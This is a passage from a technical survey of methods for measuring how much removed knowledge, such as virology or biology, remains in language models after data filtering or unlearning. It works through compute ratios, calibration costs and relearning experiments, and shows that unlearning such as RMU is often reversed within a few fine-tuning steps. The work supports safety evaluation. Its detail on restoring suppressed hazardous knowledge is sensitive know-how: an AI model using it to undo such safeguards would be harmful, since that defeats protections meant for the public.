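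Suppose the ratio fell from 0.8 for the smallest model to 0.4 for the largest. The compute that the baseline needs to match the treated model would still rise about 5,000-fold. To keep that amount constant, the ratio would have to fall to about 0.00008. The scaling laws for medical loss lead to the same conclusion, because the matching baseline's compute is

$$r\,C \propto C^{\,\beta_f / \beta_b} ,$$

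which keeps growing as long as the filtered model's loss falls with scale at all. Rathi and Radford's filtered models do improve on medical text as they grow, only more slowly than the baseline.

As with leakage, a developer who has set a limit on how much virology a released model may know also needs an absolute figure, such as the size and training compute of an ordinary model that knows as much virology as the released one.

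## What calibration costs and what cheaper estimates lose

Measuring an equivalent exposure is expensive because the developer has to train a reference model from scratch for every point on the calibration curve. Each model size and domain also needs its own curve. A curve costs a few dollars for the small models used for the published leakage figures, but for a frontier model it would cost several times as much as the model itself.

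### Ten points at two scales

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter per token. The largest story model that Shilov and colleagues trained has 64 million parameters, so one pass through the 466 million English and 718 million Spanish tokens takes $4.5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs.

A ten-point curve might use all the English text plus 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 718 million tokens of Spanish. The ten models would train on 5.8 billion tokens in total, which takes $2.2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, or about five full runs. Four fifths of that compute is used to train each of the ten models on the same English stories. Padding every story to 512 tokens, as the researchers did, roughly doubles the total. A graphics processor (GPU) that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per second would finish in under four hours, for less than ten dollars at an assumed price of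 $2 an hour. Small models use a GPU less efficiently, but even at a tenth of the speed the cost would stay below $100. Similar curves for the three smaller model sizes would add a little over a third to the cost.

A frontier model might use 500 billion parameters for each token and train on 30 trillion tokens, 0.25 percent of them virology. One training run would then take $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs. The virology text accounts for at most 0.25 percent of that, so each reference model would take nearly as much compute as the full model, and ten would take about $9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs. At the same speed and price, the curve would cost about $1.25 billion. These inputs are guesses, but whenever forget text is a small share of the corpus, a ten-point curve costs about ten times as much as training the full model.

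Calibrating four domains separately would take forty runs, ten for each. A developer could instead vary all four domains in the same ten runs, shuffling the amounts so that a model trained on a lot of virology text isn't always trained on a lot of cybersecurity text too. This works only if text from one domain teaches the model little about the others. Roland and colleagues found signs that specialist text does help outside its own domain. In their test with missing labels, a filtered model had a compute ratio of 0.99 on general text when half the specialist text got past the filter, and 0.92 when none did.

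### Fewer points, better placed

A developer evaluating one treated model needs only the part of the curve near that model's forget loss. Two reference models are enough if one has a higher forget loss than the treated model and the other a lower one. The developer then has to interpolate between them, and the result depends on the interpolation method.

On the invented curve from earlier, $L(n) = 1 + 20\,n^{-0.2}$, a loss of 2.0 corresponds to 3.2 million tokens. Reference models at 1 million and 10 million tokens have losses of 2.26 and 1.80. Interpolating linearly on the token count, as Shilov and colleagues do, gives 6.1 million tokens, nearly twice the true figure. Interpolating on the logarithm of the token count gives 3.7 million. Both estimates are too high because the curve lies below the line between the two points, but the gap is much smaller on a logarithmic scale. With reference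 models at 2 million and 4 million tokens, linear interpolation gives 3.4 million, so the choice of method matters less when the points are close together. Between zero and the smallest exposure, only linear interpolation is available, because zero has no logarithm.

A developer can therefore use each estimate to choose the size of the next reference run. The runs at 1 million and 10 million tokens give an estimate of 3.7 million, and a third reference model trained on that many tokens has a loss of 1.97. Interpolating on the logarithmic scale between 1 million and 3.7 million then gives 3.25 million tokens, within 2 percent of the true value. A fourth run at a new token count would add little, because chance differences between training runs now affect the estimate more than the shape of the curve does. By the error rule given earlier, 0.05 nats of this noise changes the estimate by about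 25 percent. Extra money is better spent on repeating the nearest reference runs with different random seeds.

Three runs cost much less than ten, but still about $375 million for the assumed frontier model. They also have to happen one after another, because each result determines where to place the next point.

### Compute curves come almost free

A compute curve requires less training because its baseline models train on all the data, so the same series of models can be used for every domain. Adding a domain requires only a new test set.

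Shilov and colleagues trained a ladder of four models on Wikipedia. The three smaller models together took only 32 percent as much compute as the largest, which the researchers needed anyway. Rathi and Radford trained six baselines, which together took 1.4 times as much compute as the largest of the six alone.

Roland and colleagues trained no smaller models for their curve. They tested each baseline about 100 times during its own training, at equal intervals, and fitted their curve without a floor, $L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$, to the losses on each domain. The fit minimizes the squared differences between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. Inverting the curve turns a treated model's loss $\ell$ into a number of steps:

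$$s = \left(\frac{A}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha} - s_0 .$$

The compute ratio is this number divided by the number of steps the same formula gives for the baseline's final loss. The researchers put both losses through the formula, rather than dividing by the actual length of the run, so that errors in the fit would cancel. They cancel completely only if the fit is wrong by the same factor everywhere. If the fit is accurate at the end of training but 10 percent too high halfway through, a ratio of about 0.5 will also be 10 percent too high.

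For most model sizes, they trained three baselines with different random seeds and fitted one curve to the pooled measurements, because fitting a separate curve to each seed would have added noise to the ratios. Because of the pooling, the published 90 percent intervals cover only the variation between three runs of the treated model and leave out uncertainty about the baseline. With an exponent of 0.1, a baseline whose final loss was 0.5 percent too low by chance would make every ratio at that model size about 5 percent too low. All methods at that size would share this error, so comparisons between them would still hold, but a trend across sizes might not. This matters most for the models with 2 and 5 billion parameters, which are compared with a single baseline run.

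### Why unfinished runs overstate the equivalent

The learning rate sets how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step. A high rate makes progress fast but keeps the parameters jumping around a good solution, so developers lower it towards the end of training. The parameters then settle, and the loss drops noticeably. Roland and colleagues hold the rate constant for most of the run and lower it over the last 10 percent. About 90 of their 100 measurements therefore come from a model whose parameters have not yet settled, whereas every treated model has already settled.

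A model whose learning rate has been lowered can match the loss of one that has trained for much longer at a higher rate. Suppose lowering the rate reduces the loss by 2 percent at any point in training, and loss falls as a power of training steps with an exponent of 0.1. A model whose rate hasn't been lowered then needs $1.02^{10}$, or about 1.22, times as many steps to reach a given loss. If such models are used for comparison, a treated model equivalent to a finished 5,000-step baseline will appear to match 6,100 steps.

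Dividing by the number of steps that matches the baseline's own final loss removes most of this bias. If the full baseline ran for 10,000 steps, its settled loss corresponds to 12,200 steps on the unsettled curve, and the ratio is the correct 0.5. But the last ten measurements were taken while the rate was falling, and they pull down the end of the fitted curve. If the baseline's final loss then corresponds to only 11,000 steps, the ratio rises to 0.55. A developer who skips the division and reads a number of steps or tokens straight from the matching checkpoint gets the full 22 percent error.

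The ladders avoid the problem because each of their models finishes its own schedule. A single run can avoid it too, using a method that Bryant and Liu (2026) apply in *Practical Scaling Laws* and credit to Hägele and colleagues. They train one model at a constant learning rate and, at several points, branch off short cooldowns that lower the rate. Each branch ends as a finished model with a different training length. If the cooldown takes a tenth of each training length, training models at ten evenly spaced lengths takes as much compute as 1.45 full runs, compared with 5.5 if each is trained separately.

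Cooldowns correct the learning rate but don't turn a compute curve into a token curve, because a shorter run also has less general text. Branching could help with that too. A developer could train one filtered model for 90 percent of its run, then finish the run in ten separate branches, each with a different amount of virology text added. The ten reference models would take as much compute as 1.9 full runs instead of ten. Nobody seems to have tried this for equivalent exposure.

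Branching could bias the estimate because a model may learn more from text it reads late in training. In the story experiment by Roland and colleagues, models that branched off from a filtered model and then trained on a mixture rich in one topic had a ratio of 1.03 on that topic, compared with 0.96 for models that had the topic mixed in throughout. In the specialist domains, the two approaches gave similar results. If late text does count for more, the branched reference models will have lower losses than they should. The treated model will then match a smaller token count, and the estimate of its exposure will be too low.

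### One reference model and an assumed exponent

The cheapest token estimate uses a single reference model with $n_1$ forget tokens and loss $L_1$, and assumes the shape of the rest of the curve. For a curve with floor $E$ and exponent $\alpha$,

$$n^* = n_1 \left( \frac{L_1 - E}{\ell - E} \right)^{1/\alpha} .$$

Suppose the reference model lies on the invented curve at 100 million tokens, where the loss is 1.50, and the treated model again has a loss of 2.0. With the correct exponent of 0.2, the formula gives 3.2 million tokens. With 0.15 it gives 1.0 million, and with 0.25 it gives 6.4 million. An error of 0.05 in the exponent is easy to make, given how widely Barnett's fitted exponents varied between datasets. An error in the floor can change the estimate by a similar amount. With the correct exponent, a floor of 0.8 instead of 1 gives 6.9 million tokens, and a floor of 1.2 gives 0.8 million.

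The damage depends on how far the estimate has to reach.

| Reference model | Exponent 0.15 | Exponent 0.20 (correct) | Exponent 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 2.2 million | 3.2 million | 4.0 million |
| 100 million tokens | 1.0 million | 3.2 million | 6.4 million |
| 75 billion tokens | 0.11 million | 3.2 million | 24 million |

The bottom row is the frontier example, where the corpus contains 75 billion tokens of virology. The developer may already have an untreated model trained on the whole corpus, so using it as the reference might require no extra training. But it is the worst-placed reference available, and the resulting estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 200.

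### One reference model as a limit

The same single run can support a much firmer claim if the developer settles for an upper limit on equivalent exposure instead of an estimate. If the treated model's forget loss is higher than that of a reference model trained with 10 million forget tokens, its equivalent exposure is below 10 million. This comparison doesn't require an exponent or a floor, but it does require that loss falls as forget text is added, that the gap between the two losses exceeds the chance variation between runs, and that damage from the removal method hasn't inflated the treated model's loss. Inflated loss would make the exposure look lower than the limit when it isn't.

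A developer who has decided in advance how much virology data is acceptable can train one reference model on that amount. A reference model trained on less can also give a lower limit. If a treated model has a lower loss than a reference trained on 1 million tokens, its exposure is above 1 million tokens.

A smaller reference model can sometimes set the upper limit with far less compute. One with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the general text would take about 1 percent as much. An ordinary larger model should predict virology at least as well as a smaller one trained on the same virology text, so a treated model that does worse than the smaller reference would also do worse than a full-size one. In the earlier example with two invented curves, the smaller model's curve overestimated the larger model's exposure by a factor of about four, so its result was valid only as an upper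 limit.

The reference model can't be too small, though. A large filtered model may predict virology text better than a small model trained on a good deal of it, because the large model has learned more about everything else. The comparison then gives no limit. The argument also assumes a single pass through the text. Bryant and Liu's loss formula includes an overfitting term that grows with model size, so a larger model can do worse than a smaller one when a small forget set is repeated many times.

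### Extrapolating from small models

A developer could also measure complete curves on several small models and project them to the large one. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how reliable such projections are for ordinary pretraining loss. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models with up to 268 million.

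The result depended mostly on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they found no usable law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it predicted the larger models accurately. Small models are the hardest to tune. Only 7.9 percent of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Letting the learning rate decay before measuring the loss also cut the squared prediction error by 98 percent.

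If only the reference models were badly tuned, their losses would be too high, so the calibration curve would match the treated model to a reference model trained on too much forget text. If the treated model is badly tuned too, the errors partly cancel. Shilov and colleagues used one learning rate for all four sizes of story model. Comparisons within each size are therefore fair, but the rate may suit some sizes better than others, which is another reason for caution about their finding that leakage falls with scale.

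Tuning takes relatively little compute. By Lourie and colleagues' figures, 256 runs at each of four sizes up to 34 million parameters take about a third as much compute as a single billion-parameter run. Extrapolating to much larger models is the bigger obstacle. Their scaling laws held for about one order of magnitude beyond the fitted models. Beyond that, laws fitted to different random samples of runs diverged because each implied a different floor. The assumed frontier model is about 15,000 times larger than the largest model they fitted.

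Even short projections can be inaccurate. Bryant and Liu took five published collections of language model runs, held out roughly the 10 percent of runs that used the most compute, and predicted their losses from the rest. With the standard Chinchilla formula, the typical error ranged from about 2 to 10 percent of the loss. On the invented curve, at a loss of 2.0, an error of 2.2 percent means the exposure could be from 2.6 to 4.0 million tokens, and an error of 9.8 percent widens that range to 1.3 to 9.5 million.

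Their own formula usually predicted better, and it has a feature that would suit calibration curves. Where the Chinchilla formula rises without limit as the data shrink, Bryant and Liu make the loss level off at $L_0$, the loss of uniform guessing:

$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1 + h} ,$$

where $h$ grows as the model gets smaller or has less data. A model that has read no virology does much better than uniform guessing, so $L_0$ would be the wrong starting point for a calibration curve. A developer could replace it with the measured loss of a filtered model and set $h = b/n^{\beta}$. The curve would then start at the right place and fall towards the floor as $n$ grows. It would still apply only to one training recipe, as Bryant and Liu stress about their own fits.

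Lourie and colleagues also restrict their method to experiments in which the training data stay the same. With fixed data, models with equal loss tend to have equal capabilities, whatever their size or architecture, but they warn that this no longer holds when the data change. Reference models differ in their data by design, so even if a calibration curve is projected perfectly, the models it matches by loss may have different capabilities. Full-size reference models have the same weakness, but they can at least be given the same tests as the treated model, which is impossible with a projected curve because there is no model to test.

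### What each claim needs

The cost of calibration depends on what a developer wants to claim.

| Claim | Cheapest adequate evidence | Extra training, in full runs |
|---|---|---|
| One method removes more than another from the same model | Forget losses, checked for inflation | None |
| The model retains less than a stated number of tokens' worth | One reference model with that number | 1, or about 0.01 if a small reference works |
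| The model retains about a stated number of tokens' worth | Reference models on both sides of its loss | 2 or 3 |
| Leakage falls as models grow | Reference models on both sides of the loss at every size | 2 or 3 at each size |
| The model matches a baseline with a stated share of the compute | A ladder of finished baselines, or one baseline with cooldowns | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The last row assumes that the treated model's loss falls within the range of the baselines' losses. Measuring Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown would require extending the ladder to smaller models, which would add almost no compute.

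An estimate from one distant reference and an assumed exponent is too uncertain to support any of these claims. It can still save a training run by suggesting how much data to use for the first reference model.

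## Relearning experiments

Forget loss, and every figure converted from it, depends on a model's current predictions. A relearning experiment measures how much more training the model needs to regain the capability. The experimenter fine-tunes a treated model on forget text until its forget loss falls to the untreated baseline's. The number of forget tokens this takes is the model's relearning tokens. The two approaches give conflicting results for RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations on forget text. RMU can raise forget loss so far that the model appears to retain nothing, yet an RMU model relearned biology from about a seventh of the text that a filtered model needed.

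### Counting tokens until the baseline returns

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) trace the measure to two 2020 papers by Golatkar and colleagues, followed by Tarun and colleagues in 2023 and Lynch and colleagues in 2024. The reasoning was that if a few steps of fine-tuning restore the accuracy, the knowledge probably never left the model.

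Deeb and Roger see two problems with using relearning time to measure removal. A model might recover in 50 steps only because any model can learn the subject that quickly, so the experimenter needs a comparison model that never had the knowledge, and pretraining one is expensive. Some removal methods also aim to slow fine-tuning, which lengthens relearning whether or not the knowledge is gone.

Studies of data filtering already have the comparison model, since a filtered model is one that has trained on little or no forget text. With it, the saving in relearning can be expressed as a fraction:

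$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{\text{relearning tokens of the treated model}}{\text{relearning tokens of the filtered model}} .$$

An untreated model needs no relearning, so its savings are 1. A treated model that relearns as fast as the filtered one has savings of 0, and one that relearns more slowly has negative savings. None of the studies below reports this fraction, but some publish the token counts needed to calculate it.

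### Recovering old facts without teaching them again

When the fine-tuning text contains the removed facts, a model that gets them right afterwards may have recovered them or learned them again. Deeb and Roger separate the two by training on some facts and testing on others. One of their datasets contains questions about the years of twentieth-century events. They split it into five groups of 157 questions, apply unlearning to all five, retrain the model on four and test it on the fifth. Knowing the year of one event hardly helps with the year of another, so correct answers on the fifth group have to come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

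They tested RMU and two other unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This rate was above 88 percent for every method when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5 percent.

The recovery rate overstates how much capability returned, because it doesn't subtract the 25 percent that a model would score by guessing. If the original model scored 65 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of 57 percent, which is about 80 percent of the original margin over guessing. A model that could only guess would still have a recovery rate of 38 percent.

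Deeb and Roger also checked that the retraining wasn't teaching the answers. They generated random birth years for made-up people, took a model that had never seen any of them, and retrained it on four of the five groups. Its score on the fifth group was 31.2 percent, which is close to guessing, especially since this was the highest of several attempts.

In another test, the researchers knew that the knowledge was still in the model. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98 percent, and then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten fell to 32 percent, which is near chance. Retraining on some of these birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 92 percent, so the model had kept almost all of the knowledge.

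This method only works for facts that don't help to predict one another, so it can't test a skill such as programming. It could also miss knowledge if each fact is hidden separately, because retraining on some facts might then not expose the rest. Its result is an accuracy, which doesn't indicate how much training text a model would need to learn the remaining knowledge.

### Relearning biology and medicine

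Shilov and colleagues measured relearning in tokens. They had used four methods to remove biology from their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models, and they then fine-tuned every parameter on equal parts biology and other text. Each step used about 260,000 tokens of biology. The slowdowns in this table are calculated from the models' biology loss before fine-tuning.

| Treated model | Compute slowdown | Steps to baseline loss | Relearning tokens | Savings against the weak filter |
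|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | not reported | 50 | 13 million | 0.85 |
| Weak filter | 20 | 325 | 85 million | 0 |
| Strict filter | 25 | 350 | 92 million | −0.08 |
| SGTM | 100 | 350 | 92 million | −0.08 |

Against the strict filter, RMU's savings are 0.86. The step counts are all multiples of 25, which suggests that the researchers checked the loss every 25 steps. If so, the RMU model could have recovered at any point between 6.5 and 13 million tokens, and its savings against the weak filter could be as high as 0.92. SGTM and the weak filter would differ by only one interval, which is too small to count as a difference.

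The table also shows that SGTM did about as well as either filter when judged by relearning, although it set its model back five times as far as the weak filter did when judged by loss. Some of SGTM's extra forget loss therefore seems to be easy to reverse, as expected if deleting the reserved parameters inflates the loss.

SGTM's general knowledge is slightly worse than that of the filtered models, which alone might slow its relearning. Shilov and colleagues controlled for this by repeating the test with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models whose general-knowledge loss was about the same as SGTM's. SGTM then took about as many steps to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model, and its biology loss stayed above the strictly filtered model's for roughly the first 100 steps. Its weaker general knowledge therefore doesn't explain its resistance to relearning. But SGTM's loss fell faster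 than the weakly filtered model's at first, before the two curves merged. Shilov and colleagues infer from this that SGTM removed some aspects of biology only superficially.

Rathi and Radford ran a similar test on medicine, with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered baseline. At the largest size, this took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking and 13 times as many after token removal. The RMU model's medical loss started about 7 nats above that of the token-removal model but dropped sharply almost immediately, while the losses of the filtered models fell gradually.

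These ratios give RMU savings of 0.33 against document filtering, 0.67 against loss masking and 0.92 against token removal. The savings vary this much because the three filtered models contain different amounts of medical knowledge. A document filter can miss medical passages in documents about other subjects, so its model has already learned some medicine and has less to relearn. Savings of 0.33 therefore mean that the RMU model is a third closer to the baseline than a model already partly trained on medicine. Token removal comes closest to producing a model with no medical training, so 0.92 is more informative than 0.33. It is also close to the result for biology.

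Token removal also beats document filtering in relearning experiments, but by less than it does when measured by loss. The loss-based compute slowdowns were over 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering, a ratio of more than 230. Relearning took about 9 times as many tokens after token removal as after document filtering. These ratios differ partly because the first measures compute and the second measures text. In compute-optimal training, the amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so 230 times the compute corresponds to only about 15 times the text.

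Rathi and Radford also found that, for every method, larger models need fewer fine-tuning tokens in proportion to their pretraining compute. This proportion fell fastest for RMU, so they expect filtering's advantage over RMU to grow with scale.

### A high loss with most of the knowledge intact

The RMU model's medical loss is too high to correspond to any equivalent exposure. Reporting its exposure as zero would make the model look perfectly filtered, but its relearning savings of 0.92 put it much closer to an untreated model.

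The relearning result can also be expressed in tokens as "effective data transferred", the quantity that Hernandez and colleagues measured. In the Wikipedia test, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million tokens of biology and the RMU model needed 13 million. Whatever remained in the RMU model was therefore equivalent to 72 million tokens of fine-tuning.

Both measurements can be correct. RMU scrambles all forget text the same way and changes only three layers, so a correction that restores one passage probably helps restore the rest. Fine-tuning can make that correction in a few steps, and the untouched layers then receive usable activations again. A filtered model has no scrambling to undo, so it has to learn the subject. Forget loss can't distinguish the two cases because it depends only on the model's output while the scrambling is in place.

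A model that relearns much faster than a filtered one has almost certainly kept something useful, but slow relearning is harder to interpret, because the knowledge may be gone or the removal method may have made the model hard to train. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method that adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text to make the model resist fine-tuning. When they tried a wide range of training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A developer who had tried only a few settings might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

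### Fixed budgets

Counting the tokens a model needs to return to baseline performance can take a long time, and some models never reach it. Roland and colleagues instead gave every model the same amount of forget text and measured how far it recovered. For their realistic domains, such as virology, the budget was 512 sequences, or about 0.5 million tokens. This is about 1.3 percent of the text on each domain in the training data of their 800-million-parameter baseline. They chose the budget to represent an attacker with limited data, and they expect a larger one to partly restore the capability even in filtered models.

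At 800 million parameters, this fine-tuning undid most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method, while the paper's modular method, GRAM, resisted it about as well as filtering. The paper gives exact figures for the smaller experiment on children's stories, where the budget was 128 sequences from each removed topic, at most 33,000 tokens. The last column is calculated from the paper's compute ratios, with the baseline at 1.

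| Method | Ratio before | Ratio after | Share of the gap to the baseline closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |

The error margins for MaxEnt are about 0.05 to 0.06, so its 89 percent is approximate, but the contrast is too large to be noise. The filtered models, again the baseline, closed two fifths of the gap even though they had never trained on the removed topics, so a recovery of that size is not evidence that a model had retained anything.

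GRAM's resistance to relearning depends on how often text from the removable domains updates the shared core. When Roland and colleagues raised the probability of such updates from zero to one in the story experiment, the ratio after fine-tuning rose from 0.78 to 0.97. At a probability of one, deleting the module was hardly more durable than unlearning.

A fixed fine-tuning budget also makes large models look more robust. Roland and colleagues increased the training text in proportion to model size, from about 2.4 million tokens per domain at 50 million parameters to about 250 million at 5 billion. The fixed budget of half a million tokens is over a fifth of the text per domain that the smallest baseline was trained on, but only 0.2 percent for the largest. They found that fine-tuning restored less as models grew, and they acknowledge that this is expected given the shrinking share. A test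 of whether removal becomes more durable with scale would have to increase the budget with the training data or continue fine-tuning until the model returned to the baseline loss.

*Deep Ignorance* used the most fine-tuning data of any published relearning experiment. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 300 million tokens of papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological risk. In an online summary, O'Brien reports that the filtered models' performance can improve but remains well below that of the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues write that earlier safeguards, which were added after pretraining, have difficulty withstanding more than a few dozen steps of fine-tuning.

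This result gives only a lower limit of 300 million tokens for the filtered models, so savings can't be calculated from it. The Wikipedia models recovered fully within 92 million. The *Deep Ignorance* models are much larger, at 6.9 billion parameters, and their unfiltered baseline was trained on far more than an encyclopedia, so the filtered models had more to learn to match it. The study also didn't use a return to baseline loss as its test. A relearning count applies to one model and one target, so a bigger count in another experiment doesn't mean a better filter.

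A user can also give a model back its knowledge through the prompt, without fine-tuning. O'Brien notes that the filtered models can still use harmful information supplied this way. Relearning tokens don't measure this.

### Adding up the recovery curve

Tran and Woo, in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a measure that has no finish line. Earlier work on image models had timed relearning in seconds, which depends on the hardware and ignores the course of the recovery. Tran and Woo add up the excess error over the first $K$ steps:

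$$\text{delay} = \sum_{t=0}^{K} \left( \Phi_t - \Phi^* \right) ,$$

where $\Phi_t$ is the model's error on the forget set after $t$ steps of relearning and $\Phi^*$ is the lowest error that training can reach. A longer delay means that the model spent more of its training far from full recovery.

This measure has some of the same problems as forget loss because the sum includes the starting error. Suppose a scrambled model starts 8 nats above the lowest loss, and this gap shrinks exponentially with a time constant of 2 steps. A filtered model starts 1 nat above the lowest loss, and its gap shrinks with a time constant of 16 steps. The area under each curve is 16, so the two models have about the same delay. Yet the scrambled model comes within 0.1 nats of full recovery after 9 steps, while the filtered model takes 37.

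Tran and Woo's own analysis leads to the same point. They prove that the delay can't exceed the starting excess loss multiplied by the condition number, the ratio between the steepest and gentlest curvature of the loss around the model's parameters. A removal method can therefore raise the limit by increasing the starting loss or by increasing the condition number, which makes the model harder to train. Their unlearning method does both by training against the forget set and mixing random noise into the weights. The proof assumes that the loss is convex, with a single valley, but a neural network's loss isn't.

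Relearning experiments treat a longer delay before the capability returns as better removal. A safer target would be the relearning speed of a model retrained without the data, since a model that relearns more slowly than that probably has something obstructing its relearning, rather than just lacking the knowledge.

### Recovery from text without the forgotten facts

Models sometimes recover unlearned knowledge when fine-tuned on text that doesn't contain it, which researchers call benign relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel. Fine-tuning the model on general descriptions of the characters was enough to make it reproduce the passage.

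The *BLUR* benchmark had attributed this effect to shared subject matter, because fine-tuning on closely related topics brought back more of the removed knowledge than fine-tuning on unrelated ones. Yoon and colleagues found that the comparison was uneven. *BLUR* trained for one pass through each set, and the sets differed in size, so some models received more updates than others. Recovery also rises and falls during fine-tuning, so a single measurement at the end can miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and took the best result during training, the advantage of related text largely disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, "lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

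They then tested whether the form of the sentences matters more than their subject. They used a dataset of questions about 200 invented authors and made a model forget ten of them. The target was the authors' full names. One fine-tuning set asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the target questions. The similarly worded set restored more names under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of one method, gradient ascent, the similarly worded questions brought the names back within a few updates, while the questions about the forgotten authors restored nothing, even though those questions contained the names.

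A model can't learn these names from text about other people, so the names must still have been in its weights. Deeb and Roger draw the same inference from their held-out facts. The result also complicates the token count, because a model may recover sooner from fine-tuning text that resembles the text used for unlearning than from other text on the same subject. Yoon and colleagues reduced this effect by rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning. A relearning test could likewise use several kinds of forget text.

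### Whether unlearning changes the right parameters

If fast relearning happens because the knowledge is still in the weights, an unlearning method that changes the weights holding it should be harder to reverse. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models that let them check this. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details update only its own random 5 percent of the eligible parameters, so they knew where the details to be forgotten were stored.

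Their localization precision measures how well an unlearning method's changes pick out those parameters. It is the probability that a random parameter from the right set scores higher than a random parameter outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the most precise of three existing methods, scored 0.515. An "oracle" that was told which parameters to change scored 0.915. SimNPO suppressed the addresses in the model's output almost as well as the oracle did.

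Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and repeatedly prompted them for the forgotten details. The oracle's models leaked the fewest email addresses. SimNPO's leaked more, and the two other methods left large parts of the forget set recoverable. For driver's licence and phone numbers, however, SimNPO and the oracle were equally resistant to extraction, despite their difference in precision.

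The email result fits the idea that precise changes last longer, but the oracle also used a different training objective from SimNPO, which could account for part of its advantage. Running one objective with and without the restriction to the right parameters would be a cleaner test.

*LACUNA*, the invented authors and the random birthdays all rely on facts that researchers added to a pretrained model, and such facts may also be unusually easy to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested eight unlearning methods on models that handle both images and text. On average, the models forgot knowledge from pretraining more slowly than knowledge from fine-tuning. A fact learned in fine-tuning can in principle be removed without losing anything the model had learned earlier, because the model before fine-tuning was similar but lacked the fact. No such earlier model exists for knowledge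 picked up throughout pretraining. Most of Deeb and Roger's datasets avoid the problem by using facts that the model had already learned.

### What changes the count

The learning rate strongly affects how quickly a model relearns. For each model, Rathi and Radford used the rate that reached the baseline in the fewest steps. With a single rate for all models, the step counts would partly reflect how well that rate suited each model. For example, a rate that suited the RMU model but not the filtered one would make RMU's savings too high.

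The target matters because the loss falls slowly near the end of relearning. On the invented curve from earlier, $L(n) = 1 + 20\,n^{-0.2}$, a model reaches a loss of 1.50 after 102 million tokens and a loss of 1.52 after 84 million. An error of 0.02 nats in the baseline's loss would change the count by 18 percent, more than twice the difference between the weak and strict filters on Wikipedia. A different target can also change how the methods rank. SGTM's biology loss stayed above the strict filter's for the first 150 steps of the main test, so SGTM would have ranked above the strict filter if the target had been a loss that the models reached in that period.

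The number of tokens per training step can distort the comparison between unlearning and filtering. The RMU model recovered in 50 steps, each with 260,000 tokens of biology, for a total of 13 million. If undoing the scrambling depends on the number of updates and hardly on the amount of text in each, then using a tenth as many tokens per step would reduce RMU's total to 1.3 million. A filtered model has to learn the whole subject, so its total should depend more on the amount of text. RMU's savings would then be about 0.98 instead of 0.85. This is plausible because Deeb and Roger recovered most of the lost accuracy by retraining on 628 questions.

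Researchers should also state the data mix and the number of passes. Shilov and colleagues count only biology tokens, which made up half of their fine-tuning text, so their models read twice as many tokens as they count. Roland and colleagues used half a million distinct tokens, but their models trained on far more in total because they went through this small sample many times.

Finally, a token of fine-tuning doesn't have the same effect as a token of pretraining. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that adding knowledge after pretraining may be less effective than including it from the start. Their Wikipedia figures suggest the opposite, at least for loss. The untreated model had trained on at least 137 million tokens of biology, and the filtered models caught up with it after 85 to 92 million. The filtered models received these tokens in concentrated form at the end of training, which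 may have made each one more effective. Without a known conversion rate, the 72 million tokens that the RMU model saved can't be read as an equivalent exposure of 72 million. Savings largely avoid the problem because both counts are in fine-tuning tokens, but the result is a fraction rather than an amount of data.

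## What developers report about released models, and whether a token count would help

Developers publish little about what they remove from training data. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, a research group that took part in *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies avoid revealing details of pretraining because of competition and copyright risks. Developers mostly publish test scores and judgements about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold.

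### A third of the margin over guessing

The most detailed company account of filtering concerns research models at Anthropic. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to drop documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They trained models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, while guessing scores 25 percent. Their unit is the share of the margin over guessing that survives:

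$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 0.67 .$$

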